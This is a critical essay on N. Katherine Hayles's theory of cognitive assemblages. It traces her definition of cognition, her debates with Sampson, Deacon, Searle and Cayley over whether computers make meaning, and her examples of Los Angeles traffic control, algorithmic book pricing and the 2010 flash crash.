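# N. Katherine Hayles's concept of cognitive assemblages

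## What is a cognitive assemblage?

A cognitive assemblage is a changing network of people and technical systems through which information, interpretations and decisions flow. The term comes from N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary and media theorist. In *Unthought Meets the Assemblage Brain* (2018), a dialogue with the media theorist Tony D. Sampson, she gives the example of a busy airport, where controllers, pilots and computers exchange information fast enough to land aircraft safely, while passengers see a landing strip and perhaps hear an announcement. Hayles wants a vocabulary for such arrangements that recognizes that computers do part of the cognitive work but also differ from people.

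### From distributed cognition to assemblages

The concept grew out of an older one, distributed cognition. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), Hayles drew on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who had studied how the crews of large ships fix their position. The crew, the charts and the instruments carry out the task together, and no single sailor does all of it. Hayles used this idea to challenge the picture of a person as a self-contained mind in command of its own thinking. Distributed cognition counts both a paper chart and a computer that plots a course as parts of the navigating system, but it isn't obvious that they contribute in the same way. Much of what Hayles has since added to the idea concerns that difference.

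In *Cognition Everywhere* (2014), Hayles extended cognition to processes below consciousness, to insect colonies and to some machines. At that stage she wrote that for the cognitive nonconscious "meaning has no meaning", because she tied meaning to a conscious self that models its relations with others. She introduced the assemblage in *Cognitive Assemblages* (2016), published in *Critical Inquiry*. The parts of an assemblage have cognition in common and connect through it. To count as cognitive, a part only has to use information to make choices within a context.

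Hayles reused the article's title for a chapter of her book *Unthought* (2017). By then she had made meaning part of her definition of cognition. This excluded programs to which nothing means anything, which could count as cognitive under her 2014 account.

*Bacteria to AI* (2025) returns to the assemblage, alongside what Hayles calls the integrated cognitive framework, a theory of meaning-making in organisms and some AI systems. In *N. Katherine Hayles, in Conversation with David Beer (Video)* (2025), the sociologist David Beer asked her how the assemblage fits, in this newer work, with the umwelt, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular organism can sense and act on it. She answered that participants enter an assemblage through their cognitive capacities, and that the umwelt specifies what those capacities are in each case. An American and a Russian may both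 say "peace" across a table and mean different things by it. Such differences become systematic between a person and a dog, or between a person and an AI system, even when the AI system's sentences are fluent.

### Cognition, with and without awareness

The concept of a cognitive assemblage depends on Hayles's definition of cognition. In *Creativity and Nonconscious Cognition* (2022), a conversation with Mary Zournazi, she defines cognition in its minimal form as "a process of interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning".

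*Can Computers Create Meanings?* (2019) uses a deciduous tree in autumn to show how little interpretation requires. When the temperature falls, the tree withdraws sap from its branches and the leaves drop. The falling temperature is the information, the withdrawal of sap is the interpretation, and the coming winter is what the cold means for the tree. The tree need not have an idea of winter, because its ancestors survived by responding to cold in this way, and that history connects the cold with winter. Hayles adds that interpretation needs at least two possible responses. If only one outcome is possible, a causal chain explains it and there is nothing to interpret.

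Hayles calls anything that performs cognition in this sense a cognizer. Every living thing qualifies, and so do many technical systems, though in very different degrees. Most cognition falls outside what Hayles calls "thinking", a word she keeps for cognitive operations such as abstract reasoning, verbal language and composing music, which she associates with higher consciousness.

She arranges human mental life, and the matter beneath it, in three layers:

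- **Modes of awareness.** These comprise consciousness and the unconscious, by which Hayles means a background scanning of the surroundings that communicates easily with consciousness. A driver absorbed in a problem snaps back to the road when the car in front brakes.
- **Nonconscious cognition.** Introspection never reaches this layer. It assembles signals from the body into a coherent picture, smooths out small mismatches in time between the senses, and picks up patterns too dense for consciousness to discern.
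- **Material processes.** These are the chemical and electrical events underneath, which Hayles does not count as cognitive when they operate on their own.

Hayles thinks philosophers have neglected the middle layer, nonconscious cognition. As Zournazi and Hayles discuss, it begins to operate 100 to 200 milliseconds after a sensation arrives, whereas consciousness needs about 500. In between, the neurons involved send out waves of activation, which Hayles compares to a child tugging at an adult's sleeve. If consciousness picks up these waves, the information enters awareness and can stay there; otherwise the waves die out.

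Those figures describe human brains. Plants and computers have no such timetable, so using one term for all of them needs a separate argument. Hayles gives one in *Nonconscious Cognitions* (2017), the opening chapter of *Unthought*. She claims that the processes serve similar functions, not that they are identical or even largely similar. Human nonconscious cognition keeps consciousness from being overwhelmed by information, and people design technical systems to do the same for them on a larger scale. This is a reasonable ground for comparison, but a looser one than the neuroscience might suggest, because experiments on how brains filter sensation can't establish that a machine interprets anything.

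### A glacier and a termite mound

This definition lets Hayles replace the familiar distinction between humans and everything else with one between cognizers and noncognizers. She counts people, all other organisms and many technical systems as cognizers, and material processes and inanimate objects as noncognizers. In *Thinking with Algorithms*, the geographer Louise Amoore quotes this distinction from *Unthought*.

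Hayles's 2014 article gives the clearest illustration by comparing a glacier with a termite mound. A glacier sliding downhill cannot choose a shady valley over a sunny one, and anyone who knows the forces at work can calculate its path. A termite mound also has no architect. It emerges because individual termites lay down chemical trails and follow simple rules. But the mound protects the colony, which gives it what Hayles calls an "intention toward" something that ice and gravity lack. The cognition can belong to the colony as a system rather than to any single termite, and the concept of assemblages builds on this possibility.

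Calculability is the weaker of the two tests in this passage, because a short computer program is at least as predictable as a glacier, and Hayles counts simple programs as minimal cognizers. Purpose alone is also insufficient. Hayles points out that a hammer has a purpose, given to it by its maker, but she excludes hammers because they lack the mechanisms through which organisms and some devices adapt their behavior. The distinction therefore depends mainly on choice, meaning whether a system takes in information and selects among responses in a way that serves some end. Hayles concedes that the boundary is disputable in places.

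### A phone searching for signal

A mobile phone that displays "searching for signal" after its owner walks into a basement is a convenient test of the definition, because all its elements are present and most are ordinary.

The phone senses radio signals from nearby masts and measures their strength. Its software interprets the measurements. A weak signal from the owner's network counts for more than a strong one from a network the owner has no contract with, so the same reading can mean "connect" or "ignore" depending on context. The phone also chooses which mast to register with, whether to keep scanning, how long to wait between scans to save battery, and when to display the message.

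Much of what determines the outcome does none of this. The radio waves, the metal of the antenna, the charge in the battery and the basement's concrete wall are merely material. The wall may matter most, because it causes the failure, but it has no alternatives to choose between.

This single cognizer becomes part of an assemblage when interpretations pass between it and others. The owner reads the message, concludes that the basement is the cause and walks upstairs. On the way, nonconscious cognition keeps the owner balanced and adjusts the grip on the phone. The phone finds a mast and registers with it. If the owner then makes a call while walking, the phone reports its measurements to the network, whose computers decide when to hand the call to another mast. Amoore highlights this interdependence from *Unthought*, in which "the cognitive decisions of each affect the others". When the owner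 switches the phone off, that cognizer leaves the assemblage, and the masts keep serving other phones.

Hayles holds that the phone makes choices, even though engineers fixed its rules in advance and one could object that the choices are really theirs. Organisms evolved to survive and reproduce, while people design computers for purposes, but she thinks a designed purpose is enough to make a selection among responses a choice.

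### What Hayles takes from Deleuze, Guattari and Latour

Hayles draws on two sources for the idea of an assemblage, and acknowledges both in *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages* (2018). The first is *A Thousand Plateaus*, in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used the word *agencement*, usually translated as "assemblage", for a provisional arrangement of bodies, tools, signs and forces. What such an arrangement can do depends on its connections, and it changes as they form and break. The second is the actor-network theory of Bruno Latour, the sociologist of science, which counts anything that makes a difference to the course of events as an actor, whether a police officer or a speed bump. Hayles keeps the idea of a flexible, constantly shifting network in which people, devices, flows of energy and material goods all take part.

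Unlike her predecessors, Hayles treats participants as existing before they join an assemblage. Deleuze and Guattari treat a subject as something that an arrangement produces, and Latour's actors get much of their character from their relations with other actors. Hayles writes of cognizers who "drop in and out of the network", which makes sense only if a pilot or a program already has capacities before joining and keeps at least some of them after leaving. This assumption suits her purposes because it lets one predict how a device will behave among other participants from what it senses and what its code allows. *Nonconscious Cognitions* accordingly warns against picturing an assemblage as an "amorphous blob", since sensors, actuators and cognitive processes give the interactions a precise structure.

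The contrast has limits because, as Amoore notes, Hayles has long argued that people and their technologies develop together, each altering the other. A person who exists before a particular assemblage may still have been shaped by earlier ones.

Hayles also departs from Latour by ranking cognizers above material forces. Latour treats a speed bump as an actor, whereas Hayles counts it among the material forces that cognizers "direct, use, and interpret", and holds that only cognizers make decisions. She disagrees on the same grounds with the new materialists, theorists such as Jane Bennett who attribute agency to matter. Speaking with Beer, Hayles grants that physical processes act on the world, but insists that they differ greatly from living systems, which have intentions. This position is in some tension with the 2016 formula that makes cognition the element common to the parts, since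 an assemblage also contains cables, fuel and concrete. The two are easiest to reconcile if the formula describes only the parts that interpret, and the rest are what those parts depend on and work with.

### Sampson's objection

Tony Sampson doubts that the cognitive parts deserve this privilege. His book *The Assemblage Brain* (2016) appeared shortly before *Unthought* and draws on Deleuze and on affect theory, which studies bodily intensities and feelings that arise before anyone has put them into words. In their 2018 dialogue, he and Hayles agree on a good deal, and both reject the thesis that the brain is a computer manipulating symbols. But Sampson complains that Hayles hasn't moved far enough away from it. In his view, she has replaced symbols with signs but still treats a nervous system, a plant and a laptop as processors of information.

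Sampson asks where the brain produces signs, if they pass upwards through its levels, and whether any scan shows the coding and decoding. His deeper worry is that people feel things before they interpret them, so an account that begins with interpretation starts too late. He cites the design theorist Donald Norman on visceral reactions that come before reflective thought. He also borrows from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead the idea that a plant responding to warmth has an immediate form of experience that does not represent anything. Sampson wonders how an account that begins with interpretation would explain the spread of a mood through a crowd, as in a mass panic.

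Hayles replies by drawing on biosemiotics, the study of how living things produce and respond to signs. She argues that computational theories of mind impose symbols on the brain from outside, whereas biosemioticians find signs in processes that biologists can observe. For example, proteins on a cell's membrane fold in ways that let them detect foreign bacteria. They then set off a process that signals to the cell that the bacteria are not part of it and need attacking. Such a sign always requires an interpretant, which Hayles describes as the "someone" for whom the sign has consequences. Information theory in the tradition of Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener measures quantities and has no such subject. Her theory also treats each level as more than a relay for the next, because more always happens at a lower level than it passes up.

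Hayles considers affective responses a form of cognition. She agrees that the body processes a great deal before consciousness registers any of it, and says that whether to call this cognitive depends on the definition. She also argues that because computers simulate emotions but do not have them, a theory built on affect can explain little about what computers contribute to an airport or an electrical grid. She finds nothing in computing that corresponds to Deleuzian terms such as "intensities" and "deterritorialization". Sampson admits that some writers overuse this vocabulary, but maintains that Deleuze, read carefully, engages with science more seriously than she allows.

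Her reply deals well with the charge that signs are only symbols under another name, because a membrane protein that distinguishes a cell from its invaders is a real mechanism that can be described without a computer metaphor. But she does not meet the request for evidence about the brain, since her example comes from the immune response and she offers no neural counterpart. She also does not address the mass panic.

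Hayles's treatment of feeling is the weakest part of her account. She classifies affect as cognition, but that doesn't show that being frightened consists in interpreting information, which was the point in dispute. She also concedes that computers have no affect. If affect is a form of cognition in people, then part of what they bring to an assemblage has no technical counterpart. Hayles says that any analysis must include the affective capacities of the humans involved. She does not explain how a feeling travels through a network whose computers can register and pass on its outward signs but cannot feel it.

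Sampson draws the boundary of the assemblage differently and would include hurricanes. He gives the example of a storm that changes direction because human technologies have warmed the sea. For Hayles, the storm is the result of the forces acting on it, and describing it in the same terms as a living thing hides what is distinctive about organisms, even single cells, which is that they can respond flexibly to their surroundings. She attributes the disagreement to different goals. He wants to expose how companies exploit feeling for profit, and she wants to describe how people and computers jointly run the systems on which daily life depends. That explanation is fair, but it doesn't settle whether feeling comes before interpretation. Sampson has since returned to the question in the chapter *Nonconscious Affect*, where he again challenges scholarship built on a cognitive frame.

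## Can computers interpret and create meaning?

Hayles defines cognition in terms of meaning, so a computer can be a cognizer only if something has meaning for it. In 2014 she thought nothing had meaning for computers. By 2019 she was arguing, in *Can Computers Create Meanings?*, that computers make their own meanings, which differ from those people make. Her view changed less because of computers than because of her account of meaning, which she now took from biosemiotics and which no longer depended on consciousness.

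### Meaning as something a sign does

The biosemiotic account starts from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided a sign into three parts. Something present, the representamen, stands for something else, the object, and a response called the interpretant connects the two. When a tree withdraws its sap in autumn, the cold is the representamen, the coming winter is the object, and the withdrawal of sap is the interpretant. Winter helps to explain what the tree does even though it hasn't arrived. The biosemiotician Wendy Wheeler concludes that meaning is "always a kind of doing", and that a sign's meaning lies in the changes it brings about. Hayles accepts this, and most of her argument about computers follows from it.

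The anthropologist Terrence Deacon uses the idea of "constraint" to explain how matter could come to respond to absent things. A constraint is whatever rules out some of the states a system could be in. Left alone, physical systems tend to lose their constraints, as a reservoir does when the dam gives way. Self-organizing systems, such as the great storm on Jupiter, spontaneously produce constraints and hold a pattern. When self-organizing chemical processes sustain one another, the whole system can begin to preserve its own constraints, as a living cell does. Because a cell works toward its own survival, a signal can matter to it.

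Computers fail by this standard. Deacon holds that a computer only passes along constraints people have imposed on it, and that what we call software's functions are really its programmers' intentions. Wheeler adds that a computer without a program of human origin is just inert metal and plastic, and that no machine chooses its inputs or has a body that feels.

### Partnership instead of autonomy

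Hayles argues that computers don't have to be autonomous to interpret and create meaning, and she doesn't claim that they are. She argues that life could not have arisen from matter without self-maintenance, but she rejects as "biologism" the inference that every later kind of cognition must arise in the same way. People, who could already make signs, built signs and constraints into computers, and computers have since evolved in partnership with people.

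She describes two "Great Inversions" that separate this process from biological evolution. In the first, design and purpose replace survival and reproduction. The second reverses the order of development. Organisms had to cope with unpredictable surroundings from the start, and humans developed abstract symbols only much later, whereas computers start with abstract symbols built into their circuits and have to acquire flexibility later.

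Deacon wrote that a finished computation leaves nothing behind except rearranged matter and energy. In reply, Hayles estimates that doing computers' work without them would occupy all 7.4 billion people then alive, full time, and that some of it would still be beyond them. This is a fair answer to the claim that computation leaves nothing else behind, but it doesn't show that the work is interpretation. Nobody thinks power stations interpret anything, though they also do work that no number of people could do.

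The first inversion is the harder one to accept. Cold matters to a tree because trees that did not respond to it died. In Wheeler's account, a sign relation likewise has some value for the organism that experiences it. The result of a calculation usually has value for the person who wanted it, not for the machine. One could therefore say that the person and the computer make meaning together, but this claim about assemblages is weaker than the one Hayles's title suggests. Hayles also wants to make the stronger claim, which requires her to find interpretation inside the machine.

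### From logic gates to choice

Biosemioticians hold that it must be possible for an interpretation to be wrong, as when a predator chases a bird that is pretending to have a broken wing. Hayles requires at least two possible responses. Both conditions are hard for a computer to meet because its basic components are deterministic.

Hayles begins with those components, the logic gates. A gate treats a signal of about five volts as a 1 and a signal of zero volts as a 0. An AND gate outputs a 1 only if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs a 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A signal may decay to 4.7 volts, which the electronics treat as a 1 and restore to five, or a cosmic ray may flip a bit and crash a program. But Hayles concedes that such errors have external causes and do not make the gates less deterministic.

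She therefore looks for interpretation at the level of whole programs, which combine many such operations with inputs that nobody can foresee. Programmers can add flexibility through recursion, which feeds a program's output back in as input; a learning system also adjusts how much weight each input gets in the next round. They can also use pseudorandomness, for example by taking a value from the computer's clock so that the same procedure gives a different result each time.

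Randomness does little to support Hayles's argument, because a tossed coin also has two possible outcomes but interprets nothing. A better example, which she mentions only briefly, is a program that saves time by anticipating the result of a subroutine and continuing, then redoing the calculation if the actual result differs. This comes close to Peirce's three-part sign, since the program acts on a result it doesn't yet have and can detect its own mistake.

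The case is stronger still for machines with sensors. Hayles cites a proposed system for docking with a free-flying satellite. It estimates the satellite's position from camera images, builds a description of the scene, interprets it and plans its next move. Such a system can make errors about the world, such as where the satellite is, as well as errors in calculation.

### The computer's umwelt and the Chinese room

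The philosopher John Searle devised the best-known argument that computers understand nothing. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives messages in Chinese. He follows a rule book to write replies that convince the people outside that he knows the language. According to Searle, the man does what a computer does, without understanding any of the messages or replies.

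Hayles asks what the computer has information about, or what its umwelt is, instead of whether it understands Chinese. It has information about time from its internal clock, about how the layers of its code fit together, and perhaps about whether it has a virus. No single component needs to hold all of this. Hayles compares this to her own ability to wake within a minute or two of five in the morning, even though she couldn't say what in her body keeps count. She argues that a computer achieves meaning within its umwelt when it reads data, performs the calculations and produces results.

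This partly justifies using the word "meaning", contrary to Deacon and Wheeler's view. They credit a tree with meaning because its reliable response connects a cue with something absent. The docking system also responds to cues to bring about something absent, and the main reason they give for treating it differently is autonomy.

Hayles's reply to Searle, however, redefines "meaning." Searle asked whether anything in the Chinese room connects the characters with what they are about, and information about clock cycles doesn't answer that question. Hayles is open about the shift and grants that computers don't understand as humans do. Someone who finds the Chinese room convincing could accept nearly everything she says about the umwelt and still hold that the computer knows no Chinese. She objects mainly to the test itself, because she thinks that Searle made human understanding the only kind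 that counts by putting a man in the room.

### What *Taroko Gorge* selects

Nick Montfort wrote *Taroko Gorge*, a program that generates poetry, after visiting the gorge of that name in Taiwan. The program is simple enough to show what Hayles's claims mean in practice. It holds lists of words sorted by grammatical function, with nouns such as "crags" and "coves" and verbs such as "dwell" and "sweep". It fills each slot in its line templates with a random word from the appropriate list, and the resulting lines scroll continuously on a green screen.

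Montfort fixed the program's vocabulary, categories, templates, colors and pace, but the program selects the words, so he doesn't control which lines appear. Hayles says that the program "knows" its data structures, grammatical categories, randomizer and display settings, but doesn't understand what any of the words mean. She also credits the computer with beliefs (that the screen will respond to its commands), desires (to fulfill the program's functions) and intentions (to execute the code). Hayles kept the passage when she revised the essay in 2019.

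This vocabulary greatly overstates what the program does. The random choice between "crags" and "coves" has no connection with context, since the program uses no information about the two words except which list they are on. Matching nouns to noun slots does depend on context, but Montfort settled that in advance, so the program makes no choice when it interprets context this way. The writer Scott Rettberg showed that the method doesn't depend on these particular words when he substituted a vocabulary of his own. His version, *Tokyo Garage*, produces lines such as "zombies contaminate the processor."

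The other works in the essay vary in how much they leave to the computer. *Sea and Spar Between*, by Montfort and Stephanie Strickland, combines language from Melville and Dickinson into about 225 trillion stanzas, but the same coordinates always give the same stanza. *Evolution*, by the poet Johannes Heldén and the programmer Håkan Jonson, is a better example for Hayles. It starts from one of Heldén's poems and repeatedly generates variants, keeping the one closest to his style. Its selection responds to context, and nobody has fixed the result in advance. Heldén told Hayles that at its best the program produced ideas and conjunctions that would not have occurred to him.

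### Cayley's codependents

John Cayley, who writes programs of this kind himself, thinks that even *Evolution* is not a cognitive assemblage. In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Codependents*, Cayley (2026) argues that human language and its digital counterpart cannot enter an assemblage on the same terms. Words on a screen look like language, but inside the machine, he says, following the theorist Aden Evens, they are formal patterns of ones and zeros governed only by the logic of the digital. A literary text, by contrast, comes into existence when someone reads it, at a particular moment and with a particular history. Pieces of software can assemble with one another because they share the same representations. A poet's thinking shares no representations with the software, so Cayley finds no feedback loop between them.

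Cayley proposes "codependency" instead. The author imagines a meaning, depends on the program to help create it, and adapts imagination and program to each other. The reader then has to treat the output as if it were language. Cayley's example is a short program that loads its own code as data and prints 256 words drawn from it pseudorandomly. He called one variable "whatIAmGenerating", knowing that the program would break the name into words for its vocabulary. The program handles the name as a string of characters, and any meaning in it comes from Cayley or his readers. He uses "co-contingency" for cases where a program's output surprises people into a reading that nobody had planned.

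This seems right as a description of *Taroko Gorge*, and better than Hayles's. The program runs the same way whatever its readers make of it. The argument is less convincing as a general objection, because Hayles never required the members of an assemblage to share a medium. She uses the umwelt precisely for cases in which they don't. Cayley also agrees with Evens that contingency does not exist for the digital. That may be true of a closed program, but a docking system's next action depends on what is in front of its camera.

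One of Cayley's own footnotes describes an exchange that is awkward for his position. After a reader questioned his comparison of language models with simpler statistical ones, he asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, about it. Claude replied that his sentence slightly overstated one point. Cayley found the exchange helpful but left the sentence unchanged. On his account, he supplied all the meaning himself by reading. But the reply answered his question and gave him something to weigh in deciding what to print, which looks very much like what Hayles means by an assemblage.

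### Programs that learn

Deacon's view that software merely expresses its programmers' intentions is hardest to maintain for programs that learn. Hayles's example in 2019 was AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind had announced in 2017. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three hours it played like a beginner, and after 19 it pursued long-term goals. After 70 hours it could beat its predecessor, AlphaGo, by 100 games to none. Hayles had stressed in 2018 how narrow the program was, but it matters to her argument because its designers did not write its strategies. She adds that people find it extremely difficult to reconstruct afterwards what has happened inside such neural networks.

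*Critical Computation* (Parisi, 2019), an article on Hayles's work, treats machine learning as a change in the form of reasoning. Conventional programs work by deduction, in which the premises already contain the result. Machine learning works by induction. The system starts from data and looks for a rule that would produce the desired output. Induction gives Hayles a far better basis for attributing choice to machines than random numbers do, because no programmer has stated the rule the system uses to interpret its input.

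In *Critical Computation*, Luciana Parisi links the nonconscious cognition that Hayles describes to a form of control in which businesses act on correlations. Parisi proposes going beyond induction to abduction, which means forming a hypothesis that would explain the data by supplying a missing rule or cause. Some automated systems for medical diagnosis already reason this way. The difference matters for meaning because a system that can suggest why two things occur together has a better grasp of them than one that only finds that they do. Under Hayles's definition, both systems interpret. She can say that one is more sophisticated than the other, but she can't explain how from the definition alone.

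### Language models and the integrated cognitive framework

*Bacteria to AI* includes revised versions of the 2019 essay and of two later essays on language models. In a short account of the book, Hayles explains that the integrated cognitive framework relates each kind of cognition to the umwelt it arises from. In her view, no species sees reality objectively, and computational media also build their own worlds.

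Catherine Bowden, who reviewed *Bacteria to AI* for the British Society for Literature and Science, describes Hayles's example of bacteria that copy part of the DNA of a virus that attacks them and later use the copy to attack the virus. Hayles's framework shifts attention from how much bacteria or computers understand, by human standards, to what things mean to them within their own worlds. It adds no new test for whether they are cognizers.

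Hayles (2022), in *Inside the Mind of an AI*, applies this approach to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A child learns the word "cup" while someone points and the cup goes to the child's mouth, so the child associates the word with touch, movement and feeling. GPT-3 links "tree" with "bark", "leaves" and "roots", but has no experience of trees. Hayles (2023), in *Subversion of the Human Aura*, argues that the program has a model of language but not of the world. She therefore expects "fragility of reference", meaning that its text will eventually reveal its ignorance of how things work. When someone asked GPT-3 whether it was conscious, it described itself as a calculating machine without feelings, but added that it was responding only "to defend my honor".

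The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller conclude that language models such as GPT-3 do not learn meaning, which they define as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language. In response, Hayles cites the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who argues that meaning arises from connections between a linguistic form and other things, including other linguistic forms. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and GPT-3 has some. She also cites Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who reported that GPT-3 could write code that was not in its training data.

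Hayles takes a position between the extremes. She argues that GPT-3's texts have meanings specific to the program, and that literary critics can investigate these meanings as long as they don't assume that a person wrote the texts.

Scott's observation is good evidence that the model had learned something about the structure of programming languages, but we cannot tell by reading the output whether it means anything to the model. Hayles's analysis of a GPT-3 passage on the inferiority of computers illustrates the problem. She detects hints of resistance in the passage and attributes them to patterns learned from postcolonial writing. That is possible, but she cannot trace which training texts were responsible, and her own knowledge of postcolonial theory may have led her to see resistance there. Hayles does acknowledge that such interpretations are always contestable.

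Cayley raises a more basic doubt about whether an inert process without a definite body can have an umwelt at all. He also points out that language models work with tokens, often fragments shorter than a word, so the words a reader sees may not really be there. The second point seems weak, because people spell words with letters and still mean something by them.

Hayles has since cast doubt on part of her method. In *When We Became Posthuman*, an interview with Damiani (2025), she observed that close reading assumes a writer chose every word for a reason, whereas a language model picks a probable word. She speculated that machine-written fiction might follow a nonhuman aesthetic, but said that people have no real insight into what that would be.

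She also told Damiani that parts of *Bacteria to AI* were already obsolete, and Bowden found the discussion of GPT-3 slightly dated. The remark about honor is evidence about one early model, but only weak evidence about later ones. Hayles's general theory is less affected by newer models. She expected training on images and other sensory data to widen a model's umwelt, so a system that refers more reliably to the world would be consistent with the theory.

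Larsen (2026) praises Hayles's *Bacteria to AI* but had hoped it would discuss how the different umwelten are linked and how they work as a whole, and found that it ended too abruptly to do so. This omission matters because assemblages depend on those links, and newer examples wouldn't fix it. If "honor" is a pattern of correlations for GPT-3 and a matter of reputation for the person reading its reply, Hayles needs to explain what passes between them.

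## How does the concept explain infrastructure and automated finance?

Hayles developed the concept through systems that people depend on without thinking much about them. Hayward, in *N Katherine Hayles*, picks out two examples from the 2016 article, the Automated Traffic Surveillance and Control system (ATSAC) in Los Angeles and autonomous drones. *Unthought* adds financial trading, where traders often lack the time to step in that traffic engineers usually have.

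### One signal change in Los Angeles

Traffic signals could run without a police officer long before they could respond to traffic. Cabinet's *Blocking All Lanes* describes a string of interconnected signals that Houston installed in 1922. Los Angeles later added more than 50,000 wire loops under its roads and over 700 video cameras above them to sense traffic, according to a description quoted in mammoth's *jam hack* (2010).

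When a car stops at a red light, it disturbs the magnetic field of the loop beneath it, and the loop triggers software in a switching box linked to the signals. The loop also sends data to a control center, which is in the basement of CityHall, according to LA Weekly. The center combines data from many loops to show traffic conditions, and an engineer there who sees a queue forming can change the timing of the lights. When the light turns green and the driver pulls away, the next loop registers the car.

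In Hayles's terms, the wire and the magnetic field are material processes, while the software, the engineer and the driver are cognizers. The software interprets the car as a change in one loop at a certain point in the signal cycle, and the engineer interprets it as part of a pattern across many streets. The driver takes the green light as permission to go, and knows the destination, which the loops can't detect. This example partly answers Larsen's complaint that Hayles doesn't explain how different umwelten are linked, because a few narrow signals link them here, and traffic can move without the participants sharing anything more.

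In an Emerj interview, *How Unconsciousness and Technology Shape Our Chaotic Worlds*, Hayles explained why she prefers "assemblage" to "network" for ATSAC. Drivers constantly join and leave, so the system has loose boundaries, but it communicates with them through precise channels. She also described its algorithms as evolving by themselves. In mammoth's description, engineers do part of that work by adjusting the timings. This fits her concept better, because the engineers and algorithms then adapt the system together.

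The concept gives a sensible division of labor here, though a traffic engineer could probably describe the same division without it. Automated finance is a harder test because the technical participants act before the people know that anything has happened.

### The temporal gap

High-frequency trading is the automated buying and selling of financial instruments at speeds no person can follow. In *Unthought*, Hayles argues that it opens a "temporal gap between human and technical cognition". In a passage that Amoore quotes, she calls this gap "a realm of autonomy for technical agency". A program with a one-millisecond response time could respond 500 times in the half-second that consciousness needs to register a sensation.

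Trading firms can profit from small differences in speed. Hayles's *The Cognitive Nonconscious and Automated Trading Algorithms*, an earlier version of the argument, describes a trader who submits an order for 100,000 shares. A faster algorithm detects the order, buys the shares first and offers them at a higher price. Firms therefore pay exchanges to house their computers next to the exchanges' own, which saves milliseconds.

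These races soon became too fast for people to take part in. An essay in Berfrois describes algorithms that rush to cancel outdated price quotes while others rush to trade on them, with nanoseconds deciding who wins. Firms keep spending money to get faster, even though their machines already outpace people, because the profit comes from being faster than another machine.

The machines' realm of autonomy also owes a good deal to regulation. Regulation NMS, a set of US rules introduced in 2007, required firms to route each order to the market with the best price. Trading firms then had to watch every market all the time, which Hayles says virtually forced them to use algorithms. In *How Algorithms Interact*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2019) traces the rules to a choice that regulators faced in the late 1970s. Prominent economists wanted a single national electronic list of orders. The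 New York Stock Exchange and most smaller exchanges saw this as a threat to their existence and won support for separate markets linked by a computer network.

Hayles cites an estimate that high-frequency traders accounted for 75 percent of trades by 2009. In *Digital subjectivation and financial markets*, Christiaens puts their share of equity trading at 50 to 70 percent.

These trading systems are autonomous only in the sense that nobody approves each trade. People choose the strategies, set the limits and can turn the computers off, so the earlier chapter goes too far when it concludes that humans do not control how the systems operate.

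### A book for $23.7 million

Hayles introduces automated trading with a case from Amazon, where two sellers used algorithms to price a book, *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's algorithm set its price at 1.27 times the other seller's. The second seller's algorithm set its price at 0.998 times the first's, to stay slightly cheaper.

If the cheaper copy costs $100, the first seller asks $127. The second seller then raises its price to about $126.75, and the first responds with about $161. Each full round multiplies the price by 1.27 × 0.998, or about 1.267. Starting from $199, the price passes $2,100 after 10 rounds, $22,000 after 20 and $2.6 million after 40. It takes about 49 rounds to reach the $23,698,655.93 that Hayles reports. If the product of the two multipliers were less than one, the same procedure would drive the price toward zero.

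Hayles says that all this took ten days, which would mean about five rounds a day. Either seller had time to stop the loop, so this example has no temporal gap. Each algorithm responded correctly to the one number it was given, but no person or program compared the price with what a book about flies might be worth. Hayles remarks that a human would have known the figure was ridiculous, because people know more about the world.

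The case therefore shows that algorithms can go wrong for two different reasons, which Hayles's account of finance tends to conflate. They can act too fast for people to correct them, or they can take in too little information, which slowing them down would not fix.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Both problems were present on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. In Hayles's reconstruction, investors were already nervous about possible defaults by Greece and Spain. The investment firm Waddell & Reed was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4 billion in total. Its algorithm was set to keep these sales at about 9 percent of the market's total volume.

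High-frequency firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another within milliseconds at slightly lower prices. This raised the trading volume, so the selling algorithm sold more. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9 percent rule requires selling 900. If firms trade the same contracts again and volume reaches 20,000, it requires selling 1,800, even though no new buyer has appeared. The rule uses volume as a measure of demand, but much of that afternoon's volume came from firms trying to get rid of contracts they had just bought.

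The fall spread to individual shares. Accenture, a consulting company whose shares normally sold for about $50, traded at one cent, while Apple briefly traded at $100,000. Hayles identifies the one-cent price as a "stub quote" and thinks the Apple price was probably another. Firms that have agreed to always quote a price post stub quotes to meet that obligation, without expecting anyone to accept them. Many high-frequency traders, alarmed by the volatility and afraid that regulators would cancel their trades, shut down their computers, which left even fewer buyers.

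A five-second halt in trading broke the cycle. Hayles attributes the halt to the New York Stock Exchange, but an automatic safeguard triggered it on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades. The correction matters for her argument because a machine made the successful intervention, following a rule people had written beforehand.

US regulators concluded in a report that September that Waddell & Reed's order had set off the chain of events that drained the market of liquidity, meaning people or programs willing to trade near the current price. Hayles rejects this, relying on Eric Scott Hunsader, founder of the market data firm Nanex, who examined 6,483 of Waddell & Reed's trades. According to Hunsader, Waddell & Reed's broker sold in a way designed to limit the effect on the price, and liquidity vanished because high-frequency traders dumped their holdings.

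The two explanations are more compatible than Hayles suggests. She grants that the sale may have been the "last straw", and an order can start a collapse that other traders then make much worse. Her own claim is stronger than Hunsader's, since she holds that the dynamics of the system make such crashes inevitable.

Hayles's evidence includes Nanex's count of "mini-crashes" in single stocks, which were too brief to show up in daily figures. Nanex found 254 in 2006, 2,576 in 2007 and 4,065 in 2008. Hayles treats this sixteenfold rise as a clear effect of Regulation NMS, which came into force during 2007. The timing fits, but the global financial crisis also began in 2007 and 2008 and markets became far more volatile, so the counts alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

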